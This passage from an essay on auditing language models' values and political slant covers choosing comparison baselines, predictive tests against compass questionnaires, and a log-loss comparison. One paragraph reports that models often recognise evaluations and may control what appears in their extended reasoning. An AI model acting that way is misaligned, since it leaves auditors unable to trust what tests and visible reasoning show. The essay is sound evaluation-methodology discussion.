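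There is no neutral arrangement to compare the results with. In the survey by Mitic and colleagues, even the most popular value, safety, came first for only a third of Americans. One alternative is to ask users. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford Graduate School of Business, and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly perceive several popular models as left-leaning, and propose adjusting models in response to such perceptions. This makes sense for slant that readers can notice, but it would work less well for a reply that treats freedom as a matter of property, since readers who understand freedom the same way may see nothing to object to. Auditors can instead compare a model with its developer's document, an earlier version or particular groups of people who answer the same questions. Each comparison measures something different, so the auditor should choose one before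 calling any arrangement a problem.

Finally, models may recognize the test. They often guess that a researcher is behind a questionnaire, and dilemmas about faked medical trials are almost as conspicuous. Reading a model's reasoning for signs of recognition is only a partial safeguard, because a model may be able to control what appears there. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its extended thinking. The second step might use questions from real users, which are less conspicuous, but the conflicts and glossaries are harder to disguise.

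### Does the arrangement predict anything?

An audit that takes this much work should predict something that a short questionnaire can't. Chiu and colleagues tried a version of this test by comparing their value ratings for 28 models with scores on HarmBench, which measures whether models resist harmful requests. Six of the 16 values had a statistically significant correlation with the scores, ranging from 0.51 for privacy to −0.55 for sustainability. Chance alone would produce about one. But several of the models came from the same families, so they were not 28 independent cases. The comparison also doesn't show whether the ratings predicted the scores better than a simpler measure, such as how often each model refuses requests in general.

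The political version needs that comparison. An auditor could measure 30 models with both a compass test and the longer procedure, then ask them about policies that neither method covered, such as whether tenants should have a right to buy their homes from private landlords at the market price. The compass test predicts the same answer for A and B because their scores are equal. The arrangements of their values suggest that A will tend to support the right, because it makes tenants less dependent, and that B will oppose it as interference with ownership.

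She would build two statistical models, one that uses only the questionnaire and one that also uses the arrangement, and compare their errors on the new answers. If *p<sub>k</sub>* is the probability that a statistical model gave to the answer that actually occurred in case *k*, its average error over *N* cases is

−(1/*N*) Σ<sub>*k*</sub> log *p<sub>k</sub>*.

To test the questionnaire fairly, the first statistical model should use all 62 answers as well as the two coordinates. Both statistical models should make predictions for language models from families that weren't used to build either one. Otherwise, they could predict accurately by detecting a developer's style.

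If adding the arrangement doesn't reduce the error, and the uncertainty is small enough to rule out a useful improvement, then the arrangement adds nothing useful to the questionnaire's predictions of positions. If the uncertainty is too large to rule that out, the auditor needs more models or questions. She should also run the comparison for choices in new conflicts and for the reasons models give, because the arrangement might help predict those even if it doesn't help predict positions.

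The auditor can also repeat the predictions for two models with similar compass scores, this time using each model's arrangement to predict the other. If the predictions are just as accurate after the swap, the differences between the arrangements have no predictive value, and the compass test would have been enough for this purpose.
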